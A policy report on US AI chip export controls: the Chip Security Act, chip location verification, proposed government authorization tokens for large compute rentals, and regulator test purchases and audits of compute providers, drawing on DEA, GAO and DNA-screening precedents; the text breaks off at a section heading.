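The Chip Security Act would legally require checks that are now voluntary. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS.

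A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips going abroad. It would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the department can choose among several mechanisms, and that periodic inspections would meet the requirement. Operators who know an inspection's date can prepare for it, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

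This is a fair criticism, and the choice of mechanism may matter even more. CSET judges that inventory software isn't secure enough. If the department accepted it as sufficient, the law would add a lot of paperwork and catch mainly careless smugglers.

It has become clearer whether manufacturers can comply. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. The representatives did not put this in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

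The act isn't law yet. Its supporters are trying to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, so the deadline and the list of mechanisms could still change.

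The Chip Security Act covers where chips go. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would also restrict Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in data centers abroad. If both pass, the government will have a legal basis for checking locations and for restricting remote users, but the published descriptions include no requirement that providers connect the two.

### Security flaws, foreign customers and privacy

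Critics worry that a mechanism for tracking chips could give hackers a new way in. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that checking location by timing a chip's replies would extend an existing attestation system and need only a software update. It also says the bill should not be read as requiring remote shutdown. This response is fairly convincing for a simple location check, because although any new software can contain mistakes, a program that answers a timing signal is much less dangerous than one that can turn off a data center.

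Flaws in attestation itself are a more serious problem. Attestation normally protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the adversary, with months of physical access to the chips. In October 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used physical access to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They argued that this also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on those processors.

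Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and the differences may change as chips age. Verifiers can also watch for the same key being used in two places, which would reveal a copy. The system can be worthwhile without being unbreakable, because a smuggler with 600 chips would have to defeat the protection on each one, and inspectors could still visit and ask to see them.

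Foreign customers may object even to a secure system if the US government controls it. In the summer of 2025, China summoned Nvidia's representatives over alleged risks in its H20 chips, including location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia denied building any backdoors. China objected again a year later, when supporters moved to add the chip measures to the defense bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

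Chinese objections on their own are a weak argument against checks meant to keep chips out of China. Customers in Malaysia or the Gulf matter more, because they can legally choose between American and Chinese suppliers. They may accept tracking if they get something in return. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports could reduce the compliance burden by letting owners prove that they haven't diverted their chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. The executive also feared that the new rules would end up "vilifying an entire region". A government that wants such firms to cooperate should offer faster licenses in exchange for the data.

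Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source, so customers can inspect the code that runs on their servers, but they can't inspect what happens on Nvidia's side in the same way. Landmark servers run by several countries would be easier to trust than servers run only by the manufacturer or the US government.

Location data alone reveals little, since the seller usually knows the data center's address. A record that links location and attestation data to a verified customer is far more sensitive, because it would show when a company began a large project, how many chips it used and whether it was growing. Competitors would pay well for that information. It would be awkward for Nvidia to hold these records because it invests in some AI companies and decides who gets scarce chips.

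The record can keep chip identities, customer codes and customer names separate. The location verifier needs the chip's identity but not the customer's code, and the regulator can work from totals for each code without seeing names. The firm that did the KYC check would keep the names and disclose one only after a specific suspicion or a legal order. This would protect an honest start-up's privacy from a curious supplier, but not from a breach at the KYC firm.

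## Government authorization tokens for very large allocations

An authorization token is a digital permission, signed by a government, that a provider would have to check before allocating a very large amount of compute. The customer would need this permission in advance, whereas a record of who used which chips helps investigators afterwards. A single licensing office would issue all the tokens. No government seems to issue such tokens yet, so their design has to draw on related proposals and on licensing systems in other industries.

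### What the token contains and how a provider uses it

Take Rowan, an AI developer that wants to train a large language model. Its token could contain:

| Field | Rowan's token | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A company number and a public key | Stops others from using a copy |
| Compute ceiling | 5 × 10^25 operations | Limits the size of the job |
| Purpose | Training one language model | Gives grounds for revocation if Rowan does something else |
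| Expiry | 180 days after issue | Forces a new check of Rowan's owners |
| Permitted providers | Two named clouds | Keeps the job away from providers with a poor record |
| Signature | The licensing office's | Reveals any change to the other fields |

The signature works as it does in chip attestation, except that the secret key belongs to the office.

1. **Issue.** Rowan tells the office who owns it, what it plans to train and how much compute it needs. The office investigates and signs a token.
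2. **Presentation.** Rowan sends the token with its order and signs a fresh random number with its own secret key, which a thief with a copy of the token couldn't do.
3. **Checking.** The provider verifies both signatures, the expiry date and its own place on the list, and makes sure the office hasn't revoked the token.
4. **Deduction.** The provider reserves the most that the order could use. For 5,000 H100s over 60 days, that is about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which leaves Rowan with 2.4 × 10^25. If Rowan stops early, the provider returns the rest.
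5. **Renewal.** Before the token expires, Rowan updates its details and gets a new one with the remaining balance.
6. **Revocation.** The office adds the token to a list that providers consult every day. They refuse new orders and pause running jobs.

The balance is only as accurate as the provider's count, so a provider that under-reports Rowan's chips would also deduct too little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the compute rules it reviewed had established an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

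### Spending one permission twice

Rowan can easily copy its token, so if it orders 5 × 10^25 operations from each of its two cloud providers, both will see a valid signature and a full balance, and Rowan will get 10^26 operations in total.

A central ledger that holds one balance for each token would prevent customers from using the same allowance at more than one provider. Each provider would have to reserve the compute in the ledger before allocating it. If providers only checked the balance, two that checked at the same moment would both see the full amount.

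The office could instead bind each token to one provider. Rowan would get two tokens for 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, and each provider would track the balance on its own token. This would work even when the office's computers were down, but Rowan would have to apply again to move work between providers, which would weaken its position when negotiating prices.

Preventing double spending is less urgent for compute than for digital money, because a large compute allocation takes weeks to use up. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations a day. If providers reported to the office every two days, Rowan could exceed its ceiling by about 3% before anyone noticed. With 100,000 chips the overrun would be about 34%, so the largest orders would still need an immediate reservation.

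The US government has designed a central count of chips, though not of rented compute. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have had the government count licensed chips against an allocation for each country and publish the running totals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Approved data center companies would have had separate allocations. The bureau could have counted these chips fairly easily because it approved the licenses itself, whereas a ledger of rented compute would depend on reports from many providers.

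### Export licenses, approved data centers and codes in the chip

Three other permissions resemble the token but have different holders or different ways of stopping a violation.

| Permission | Who holds it | What it allows | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export license | Usually the exporter | Sending chips to a named recipient | The exporter and customs |
| Validated end user status | The data center operator | Receiving chips without a separate license each time | The exporter and the government |
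| Chip license code | Whoever runs the chip | Running the chip, or a large job on it | The chip |
| Authorization token | The customer | Renting compute up to a ceiling | The compute provider |

Even under the November 2026 export rule, a customer who rents chips does not get its own license to show another provider.

The United States extended validated end user status to data centers in October 2024. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an approved operator can receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment, except in countries under a US arms embargo. Applicants must list their current and potential customers and describe their security, their ties to blacklisted companies and how much compute each use requires. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application, and the host country's government must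 give assurances. An approved operator must accept on-site reviews and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and how those customers use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also forbid the operator to supply compute above a threshold to companies or countries of concern.

All this makes the operator more trustworthy, but the operator still does the screening, so a front company that deceives the operator still gets access to the chips. The two permissions could be combined by making tokens valid only at approved data centers.

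License codes in the chip would stop a dishonest provider from skipping the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would block very large training runs without a signed license, or require a signature for each run. The license could be time-limited, so the authority could in effect revoke it by not renewing it. The chip could always permit a basic set of safe actions, to soften the effect of an expired license. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a metered version, in which a user may perform a certain amount of training or inference (running a finished model) and then needs new permission.

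Provider-checked tokens are weaker but could be introduced much sooner, because they work with any chip. They also give foreign governments less reason to fear that the US government can switch off their data centers.

### Who has proposed prior permission

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training, and three would enforce licenses through the chip's firmware. Two would license developers or users, and two would make compute providers do KYC checks. Only a proposal by Miotti and colleagues combines approval before training with KYC checks. The comparison has no category for a permission that the provider must verify before handing over chips.

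*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), one of the chip-license proposals, calls for a "Compute Pause Button" that combines such licenses with limits on compute use, KYC checks and a chip registry. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, also among the eight, gives an example in which the US government first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations, then sets up oversight and licensing within about a year.

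Some proposals for national rules also focus on authorizing developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be authorized to train potentially risky frontier systems. An article in Lawfare considers a single license that a developer would need before starting and could lose at any later stage. In 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework for developers of sophisticated models, but their September 2025 bill concentrated on testing models before release.

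Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* proposes something closer to a provider check, in which developers, data centers or both would register training runs in advance. If both registered, the government could compare their accounts. But no one would have to wait for approval before starting a run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives providers a broader role as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, which would put them in a good position to check tokens.

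In the United States, a token requirement would probably need a new law. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a comprehensive regime for licensing AI hardware and the creation of frontier models would likely require substantial legislation.

### How American pharmacies order controlled drugs

US law already requires suppliers to check a government-issued permission before they sell the most tightly controlled drugs, such as oxycodone. Pharmacies used to need a numbered paper form from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for each order. Since 2005, they have also been able to order electronically with a digital certificate.

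The pharmacy's buyer passes an online identity check, and then the person responsible for the pharmacy's DEA registration approves the buyer's request. According to DEA's *CSOS (Controlled Substances Ordering System) Q&A*, the certificate is free and takes about three or four business days after final approval. The buyer signs each order with the certificate. DEA's *About Digital Certificates* explains that suppliers verify it with the agency before they fill the order.

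Each certificate is valid for one registered location, and the supplier may ship only there. DEA's *Electronic Orders for Controlled Substances* (2005) explains why the agency also wanted suppliers to report every other business day. The agency could track the numbered paper forms, but a buyer can sign any number of electronic orders with one certificate, so the agency needed frequent reports to see who was ordering and how much. This resembles the double-spending problem, and the agency chose quick reporting over a balance that suppliers deduct from.

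No public figures seem to exist on forged orders, stolen keys or wrongly issued certificates. This is weak evidence that such fraud is rare, since the agency may not publish them. The best-known failures involved buyers who were entitled to order. In 2011, two registered pharmacies in Sanford, Florida, a city of about 53,000 people, together ordered more than 3 million doses of oxycodone. A perfect signature check would have passed those orders, because the certificate sets no limit on quantity. A compute token would improve on this if it capped the size of the allocation.

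The system is cheap. In 2005 the DEA estimated that an electronic order would cost the buyer and supplier a total of $5.60, compared with $39 for a paper order. The agency's own costs are also modest. DEA (2025) expected a new online system to raise them from about $3.5 million to $5.8 million a year, or about $62 for each of roughly 93,500 applications, a third of them new and the rest renewals. A new application would take applicants 1.75 hours instead of 3, largely because they would need to telephone the agency less.

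These costs are a fair guide to what it would cost to issue and renew tokens, but not to what it would cost to decide who should get one. A pharmacy already has a license and a known business, and nobody has to check whether it is secretly buying for a foreign military.

### Testing the case for tokens

The case for tokens depends on three premises: large allocations are few, a government can vet customers better than providers can, and a token's signature is harder to forge than a customer's documents.

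#### How many customers would need one

*On the compute governance era and what has to come after* quotes Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. That estimate is now old, and many more companies can now afford an allocation of that size. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost $3.6 million for 60 days.

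The premise is much more likely to hold at 10,000 chips, or $36 million for the same period. But thresholds may have to fall as algorithms improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as thresholds fall, because more actors become able to break the rules. Companies that run finished models for millions of users also rent very large numbers of chips, so the office would have to either issue tokens for that work too or trust customers who say they aren't training models.

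#### Whether the government vets better

A government has intelligence reports and tax records that cloud providers can't see, which should help it detect front companies with known foreign connections. It has no such advantage with a new company that has clean records. The provider may even know more about such a company, because its engineers have talked to the company's engineers.

Central vetting has another benefit, which doesn't require officials to be better at it. Suppose each of five providers has a 70% chance of recognizing Larch, the front company that rents chips for a Chinese group. Larch needs only one of them to fail:

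chance that at least one provider accepts Larch = 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

If a single office screens as well as each provider does and allows no second attempt, Larch has a 30% chance of getting through. Requiring the providers to check as well lowers this only to about 25%, because Larch can still try all five. If the token is bound to one provider that Larch must name beforehand, the chance falls to 9%. This reduction is a better reason to bind tokens than preventing double spending is. However, these figures hold only if the checks are independent, and the group behind Larch can always apply again through another front company.

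If the office approves Larch by mistake, the token at first makes matters worse, because a provider's compliance staff will be reluctant to question a customer that the government has just approved. But once somebody discovers the mistake, the office can cut Larch off at every provider within a day, which no single provider can do.

#### What a signature proves

Fake company documents are easy to make, but a properly made digital signature is practically impossible to forge with present methods. An evader could still lie in the application or obtain an approved company's key. The DEA worried that former employees could use their certificates to place orders that looked genuine, so it required companies to report within six hours when someone loses the right to sign. Buyers can also install a certificate on several computers, which is convenient but gives thieves more places to steal it from.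 A government could reasonably require compute customers to keep their keys in hardware that prevents copying.

An approved holder can also evade screening without forgery by sub-letting its chips. Rowan could use half of its ceiling and secretly pass the other half to a restricted company. The office's signature and Rowan's would both be genuine, and the stated purpose would match because both companies would be training language models. A ban on sub-letting gives the office grounds to revoke the token, but someone still has to discover the violation. The threat of revocation should still deter an established developer, because losing its token would stop its own work at every provider.

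Tokens would be more useful in ordinary resale, where the user's name often gets lost. The reseller could be required to pass on the user's token before the cloud provider released the chips. A code could replace the user's name, as in the joined record of chips and customers.

### Delay, favoritism and a single point of failure

Existing export licensing suggests how long customers might wait for a token. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and took 38 days on average. In 2025 exporters complained of the worst backlog in decades. If 10,000 H100s stood idle for 38 days, the customer would lose about $23 million. Buyers usually arrange orders of this size well in advance, as Egan and Heim pointed out, so the office could often finish its work before the chips were free. A start-up that has just raised money and finds spare chips would suffer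 more. A legal deadline would help, but the office shouldn't approve applications automatically when it misses one, because evaders could then benefit from flooding it with requests.

Favoritism is harder to prevent. A company might bribe an official to delay a competitor's training run by two months, and a president could use tokens to reward friendly companies. Even without corruption, companies can lose permissions when policy changes. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew an older form of validated end user status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China with 120 days' notice. It described this as closing a loophole, not punishing a violation. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would limit officials' discretion, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

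The danger would grow if officials also decided how much compute the whole country may use. The DEA sets national production quotas for controlled drugs, and Premier (2026), a company that buys supplies for hospitals, argued that they contribute to shortages. Wosińska and Graham (2026) wrote in *Comments on DEA’s proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* that the agency's latest plan to prevent shortages misdiagnosed the problem. A token office can avoid this trouble by judging each application separately and setting no national total.

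Applications would also reveal business plans. Anyone who sees that Rowan has asked for three times its previous ceiling can guess that a much larger model is coming. Providers need to know only whether the balance covers an order, so the ledger could return only yes or no, without showing the ceiling. There is a small precedent in the drug system, where the DEA replaced the registration numbers on certificates with a coded version after some companies objected to displaying them. The office would still have all the information in the applications, so its staff would need strict rules against passing it on or trading shares.

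A central office is also an obvious target for hackers. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created more than 500 false certificates. A stolen token key would be far more useful to an evader than a forged passport, because every provider would accept tokens signed with it. The government could require two agencies to sign each token with separate keys. It could also have providers check each token against a log of those it has issued, which would expose a false token even if its signature was valid.

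The token office can fail without an attack. Pharmacies keep paper forms for when their certificates or computers don't work. As a similar fallback, compute providers could let running jobs continue during a failure and accept bound tokens they had checked within the past week, while putting new applications on hold. A longer interruption would be more damaging. During the 16-day government shutdown of October 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped processing ordinary export licenses. The law would have to fund the token office through shutdowns, or developers could lose weeks to an unrelated budget dispute.

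The staff would be affordable as long as the threshold stayed high. If 500 applications a year took 80 hours each, the office would need about 22 people. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4.4 million a year. Adding a computer system and help desk as expensive as the DEA's would bring the total to about $10 million, or $20,000 per application, which is less than 0.1% of the price of 10,000 H100s for 60 days. With a threshold low enough to produce 5,000 applications, the office would have to hire more than 220 of the few people who understand both AI training and hidden corporate ownership.

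## Test purchases and audits by regulators

Every measure so far depends on somebody carrying out a check, such as a salesperson asking about a parent company or a provider looking up a token. A regulator has four ways to find out whether these checks are done. In a paper audit, it reads the provider's written procedures. In a file review, it picks some customers and checks whether staff followed those procedures for them. In a test purchase, its agent poses as a customer whom the provider should refuse. With a whistleblower reward, it pays employees who report violations.

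The front company Larch rented 1,000 H100s for a Chinese group through a reseller that had a good written rule but didn't apply it. A test purchase and an audit would each have revealed something different about that reseller. The staff times are rough assumptions.

| Method | What it would find at Larch's reseller | What it would miss | Regulator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper audit | A rule to ask every large customer about its parent | That nobody asked Larch | 20 hours per firm |
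| File review | No answer about the parent in Larch's file | A convincing lie in a complete file | 4 hours per customer |
| Test purchase | Sales staff who rent out 1,000 chips without asking | Larch itself, which is already a customer | 10 to 400 hours |
| Whistleblower reward | The emails that support staff got from the group | Anything employees haven't noticed or are afraid to report | Unpredictable |

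The regulator has to choose which files to review, since a provider will offer its best ones. It should pick customers from the billing records, because a customer the provider never screened may have no file. Suppose a provider has 100 large customers and never checked the owners of five of them. A random sample of 30 has an 84% chance of including at least one of the five. Reviewing all 100 would take 400 hours at four hours per file, so a full review may be the better choice for large customers.

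### What has been proposed for compute

Egan and Heim propose spot checks of companies seeking compute, not of the providers. To get providers to comply, they would use penalties, some coaching by the regulator, and a financial reward for employees who report violations. If the threat grows, they would also have government staff search for violations, such as undisclosed resale. They expect regulators to know much less about the technology than the firms under supervision. This is a good argument for test purchases, because an agent doesn't need to understand how a provider's screening works to see whether it stops anyone.

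The January 2024 proposal relied mainly on paperwork. It would have required annual certifications and let the Commerce Department inspect each provider's written program and point out shortcomings (Commerce Department, 2024). Failing to create a program or file a certification would itself have been a violation. The certification form would have asked about verification tools, supervision of resellers, and the numbers of employees and customers, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*.

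Providers' yearly figures on failed verifications would have been hard to interpret, because a low figure could mean either that customers were honest or that the checks were lax. The department asked for comments on whether to require internal or third-party audits and whether to approve every program itself. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. Reading 1,837 programs at 20 hours each would occupy about 18 people for a year, and would not show whether the programs worked in practice.

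There is very little public evidence on how compute providers respond to deliberate tests of their screening. Reviewers had an H100 running on Hyperbolic in under 25 seconds, but they were testing the service and weren't posing as someone it should refuse. The most useful evidence comes from other industries.

### Asking 3,700 firms for an anonymous company

The largest test of this kind looked at firms that set up companies for other people, which is directly relevant to compute because evaders need front companies. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. They posed as customers of varying risk, from harmless consultants to would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. International standards require these firms to identify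 their customers, but nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity document.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries, randomly varied whether the email mentioned international law, penalties or ethical norms. Firms in the mostly rich OECD countries complied significantly less than firms in tax havens. Regulators therefore shouldn't test only foreign providers on the assumption that American ones screen better.

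These experiments are strong evidence that front companies are easy to obtain, and reasonable evidence of how a small GPU marketplace might treat an unusual sign-up. They are much weaker evidence of how a provider would handle a contract for 1,000 chips. Forming a company costs little and takes a few emails, whereas a customer for 1,000 chips has to talk to salespeople and show that it can pay several million dollars. It is also unclear whether firms that didn't reply in the experiments were refusing or had missed the email.

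### DNA fragments from 36 of 38 suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem similar to that of compute providers. Many voluntarily screen orders for dangerous sequences, but each sees only its own orders. To test this screening, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using a pseudonym and the address of an office-based nonprofit with no laboratory. Each fragment was legal to sell on its own, and 36 suppliers shipped them. Only one supplier asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the order, and it did so because of a toxin rather than the influenza fragments.

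The researchers later retested eight American firms, after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken with them. All eight shipped again, even though the researchers did not disguise the order this time. Telling a firm about a weakness may therefore achieve little if the firm has no duty to fix it.

It is less clear how many of the suppliers were careless. Several told the researchers that they had detected the orders but shipped them because they were legal, and that they would lose customers if they demanded authorization. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, also objected that sellers knew the customer was affiliated with MIT. If so, some sellers may have trusted a well-known university, which is a less serious failing than not checking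 at all.

A test purchase measures a compute provider's compliance only if the provider has a duty to refuse the order. If five providers each rent 600 H100s to an unknown company, this shows that a customer can evade screening by splitting an order, but none of the providers has necessarily broken a rule.

### Undercover purchases by GAO

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has made undercover purchases for many years. Several of its tests involved radioactive material, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states license according to how dangerous the quantity is.

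GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three fictitious companies that leased empty premises and applied for licenses. Officials visited all three and questioned two of them closely, and those two applications failed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the investigators admitted having trouble describing a business that didn't exist. The third official saw an empty site but accepted a promise to build and hire later. GAO used that license to get sellers to commit to several quantities that each fell below a stricter category but together reached it.

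This is decent support for Egan and Heim's spot checks on customers, though it comes from only three cases. But an empty building is a much weaker warning sign for an AI company, which can rent all its chips and let its staff work from home.

For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators ordered radioactive material with forged licenses instead of applying for real ones. Two sellers shipped the material, and the investigators refused delivery. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that the investigators used five shell companies and that a third order failed because the forgery was noticed. According to Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials*, GAO didn't try to buy larger quantities, which are subject to stricter checks. The result is therefore evidence only about lightly checked orders. It also supports having compute providers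 verify an authorization token with the office that issued it, since the sellers had no duty to ask the regulator whether a license was real.

*Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes an earlier test in which a front company bought 11 kinds of sensitive military and dual-use items inside the United States, sometimes with only a name and a credit card. Sellers had no legal duty to investigate domestic buyers, so the test, like the DNA orders, revealed a gap in the law more than a failure to follow it.

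The closest parallel to a negotiated compute contract is a 2017 test of a program that gives surplus military equipment to police forces. GAO invented a law enforcement agency and a statute that supposedly authorized it. Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) reports that defense officials corresponded with the investigators by email and recommended changes to their application. Stars and Stripes' *Federal sting finds lax control over transfers of restricted military surplus* reports that the program approved more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million less than a week after the requests. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1.2 million would rent about 670 H100s for a month. Personal contact isn't a safeguard if staff see their job as helping the applicant, and a salesperson on commission has an even stronger reason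 to help.

#### Whether anything changes afterwards

A failed test doesn't force anyone to act. In March 2024, the NRC's commissioners split evenly on a draft rule that would have made sellers verify licenses for the quantities GAO had bought. GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open in March 2026.

Tests seem to work better when they are routine and have consequences. Since the 1990s, US states have had to send teenagers into shops to try to buy tobacco, and a state can lose federal money if too many shops sell it to them. The share of shops that sold tobacco in these tests fell from about 40% in 1997 to under 10% by 2011. Other anti-smoking policies probably contributed. Shops could also comply easily by asking anyone who looked young for identification, whereas a compute provider has no equally simple way to recognize a front company.

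### How many tests are enough

If a provider's screening fails at a constant rate and the tests are independent,

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^number of tests

With a failure rate of one in five, ten tests find a failure with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Rarer failures take many more tests:

| Real failure rate | 10 tests | 30 tests | 60 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
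| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |

A provider can pass every test purchase even if its screening sometimes fails. With a 10% failure rate, it would still pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 30 passes can't rule out a failure rate near 10%. An evader needs only one failure, and if screening fails one time in five and each attempt is independent, that takes five attempts on average.

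Small numbers of tests are also a poor basis for ranking providers. If two providers each fail 20% of tests on average, and a regulator tests each of them ten times, one will fail at least two more tests than the other about 40% of the time by chance. Publishing a ranking based on so few tests would punish some firms for bad luck.

A large provider would also notice 30 new companies asking for 1,000 chips each. The regulator could instead test ten providers three times each. Three tests have an 88% chance of exposing a provider that fails half the time, but only a 49% chance of exposing one that fails one time in five. For large contracts, test purchases are therefore good for finding very bad screening and estimating how the industry performs overall, but they can't show that a particular provider screens well.

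Test results also depend on how convincing the fake customer is. If a provider misses a crude disguise, that is strong evidence of weak screening, but catching one does little to show that it would stop Larch, whose owners can employ real engineers and wait a year. GAO's investigators struggled to answer questions about an invented business, and a regulator's agent would probably struggle more with questions about training a language model. A provider's pass rate in tests may therefore overstate how well it would do against a capable evader.

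### Testing a large order without paying for it

Renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $5.4 million, but a regulator can learn most of what it needs before paying. In the 2009 test, a seller confirmed that it would sell an instrument costing over $7,500 without verification, and investigators then didn't buy it. They also bought a single $735 component and got a price quote for up to 100 more. GAO reported that in 2007, letters of intent were enough to get two suppliers of radioactive devices to quote prices and commit to shipping.

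A test of a compute provider could go as follows:

1. The regulator registers a company whose ownership leads to a fictitious parent in a restricted country. It decides beforehand which public record a competent check should find.
2. The company asks the sales team for 1,000 H100s for 90 days.
3. The agent answers the provider's questions and records each one, including when the provider first asks about ownership.
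4. If the provider offers a contract, the agent asks whether any checks remain before the chips become available.
5. If none do, the agent signs, uses the chips for an hour, and then reveals the test.

The fourth step protects honest providers. Many firms probably quote a price first and leave the full check until just before they grant access, so ending the test at the quote would wrongly count them as failing. The final hour costs $2,500. The provider may also want a deposit, which at 10% would be $540,000, so the law should require providers to refund it. The agent should cancel quickly, partly because the provider would lose about $420,000 in rent if it held 1,000 chips idle for a week.

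Test purchases can check more than sign-up. A regulator could have a small, verified test customer register a new parent company in a restricted country, then measure how long the provider takes to notice. It could also pay for two accounts from the same source to see whether the provider links them. Either test would need only a few chips if the provider applied the same procedures to small customers as to large ones. Many providers sensibly won't, so the regulator would have to read the provider's procedures before counting the result as a failure.

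Some of the fake customers should give the provider no reason to refuse them. Otherwise, a provider that refused every unknown company would pass every test. In the company-formation experiment, low-risk customers gave the researchers a baseline for judging how firms treated the others. A regulator could also use such customers to estimate the rate of false positives. If a provider turned away 9 of 10 suspicious customers and 8 of 10 ordinary start-ups, its screening would barely distinguish between them.

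### Legal authority and entrapment

A test purchase involves lying to a private company, and often making false documents, so whoever runs it needs legal protection. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) had clearance from a university ethics board for *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, and Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that the FBI had approved the DNA orders. Outside researchers who want to test compute providers would be wise to get similar approval or seek a law that protects good-faith testing.

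The Bureau of Industry and Security is in a better position because the 2018 export-control statute lets it conduct undercover investigations and inspect firms' records. The statute may not clearly cover routine tests of firms that nobody suspects, so Congress should authorize them explicitly. Tests abroad also need the host government's consent. In Singapore, for example, an American agent who lied to a provider might commit fraud, the offense that some server buyers there are charged with.

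Entrapment is a limited obstacle to test purchases. In US criminal law, it requires officials to induce a crime that the defendant wasn't already inclined to commit. Merely offering an opportunity isn't inducement, so an agent can safely place an ordinary order. Offering three times the market price, or continuing to plead after a refusal, would give the provider a much stronger defense and make the test less realistic.

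A bigger legal problem is that the fake customer isn't really Chinese. If a provider rents 1,000 chips to it, no restricted company has received any compute, so the provider may not have broken the license requirement. The regulator could punish the provider for failing the test only if the law required providers to check their customers, as the 2024 proposal would have done. Otherwise, the test would mainly give the regulator a reason to review the provider's real customers.

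A private warning and a deadline seem reasonable for a first failure. Edison and colleagues waited more than 90 days after telling the suppliers before they published. A regulator could give firms a similar period, then retest them and fine those that fail again. Penalties for ordinary violations deter only when detection is likely, so frequent tests would also make those penalties more effective.

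### Training to the test

Providers will try to learn what a test looks like. If every fake customer is a three-month-old company that asks for exactly 1,000 H100s, sales staff will check those companies thoroughly and treat everyone else as before. The regulator can vary the size, country and age of its companies, but it has to set up the older ones years ahead. It could also recruit real firms to place orders on its behalf. These firms would have genuine histories, but they might reasonably worry about how the provider would treat them afterwards.

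Some preparation for tests is useful. If providers start looking up every large customer's parent company because a test might depend on it, they will also catch careless evaders. Preparation is harmful when a provider tries to recognize the regulator instead, for example by sharing a list of suspected test companies with other providers. The warning systems meant to catch evaders would be well suited to sharing such lists, so their rules should forbid it.

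### Paying for information from inside

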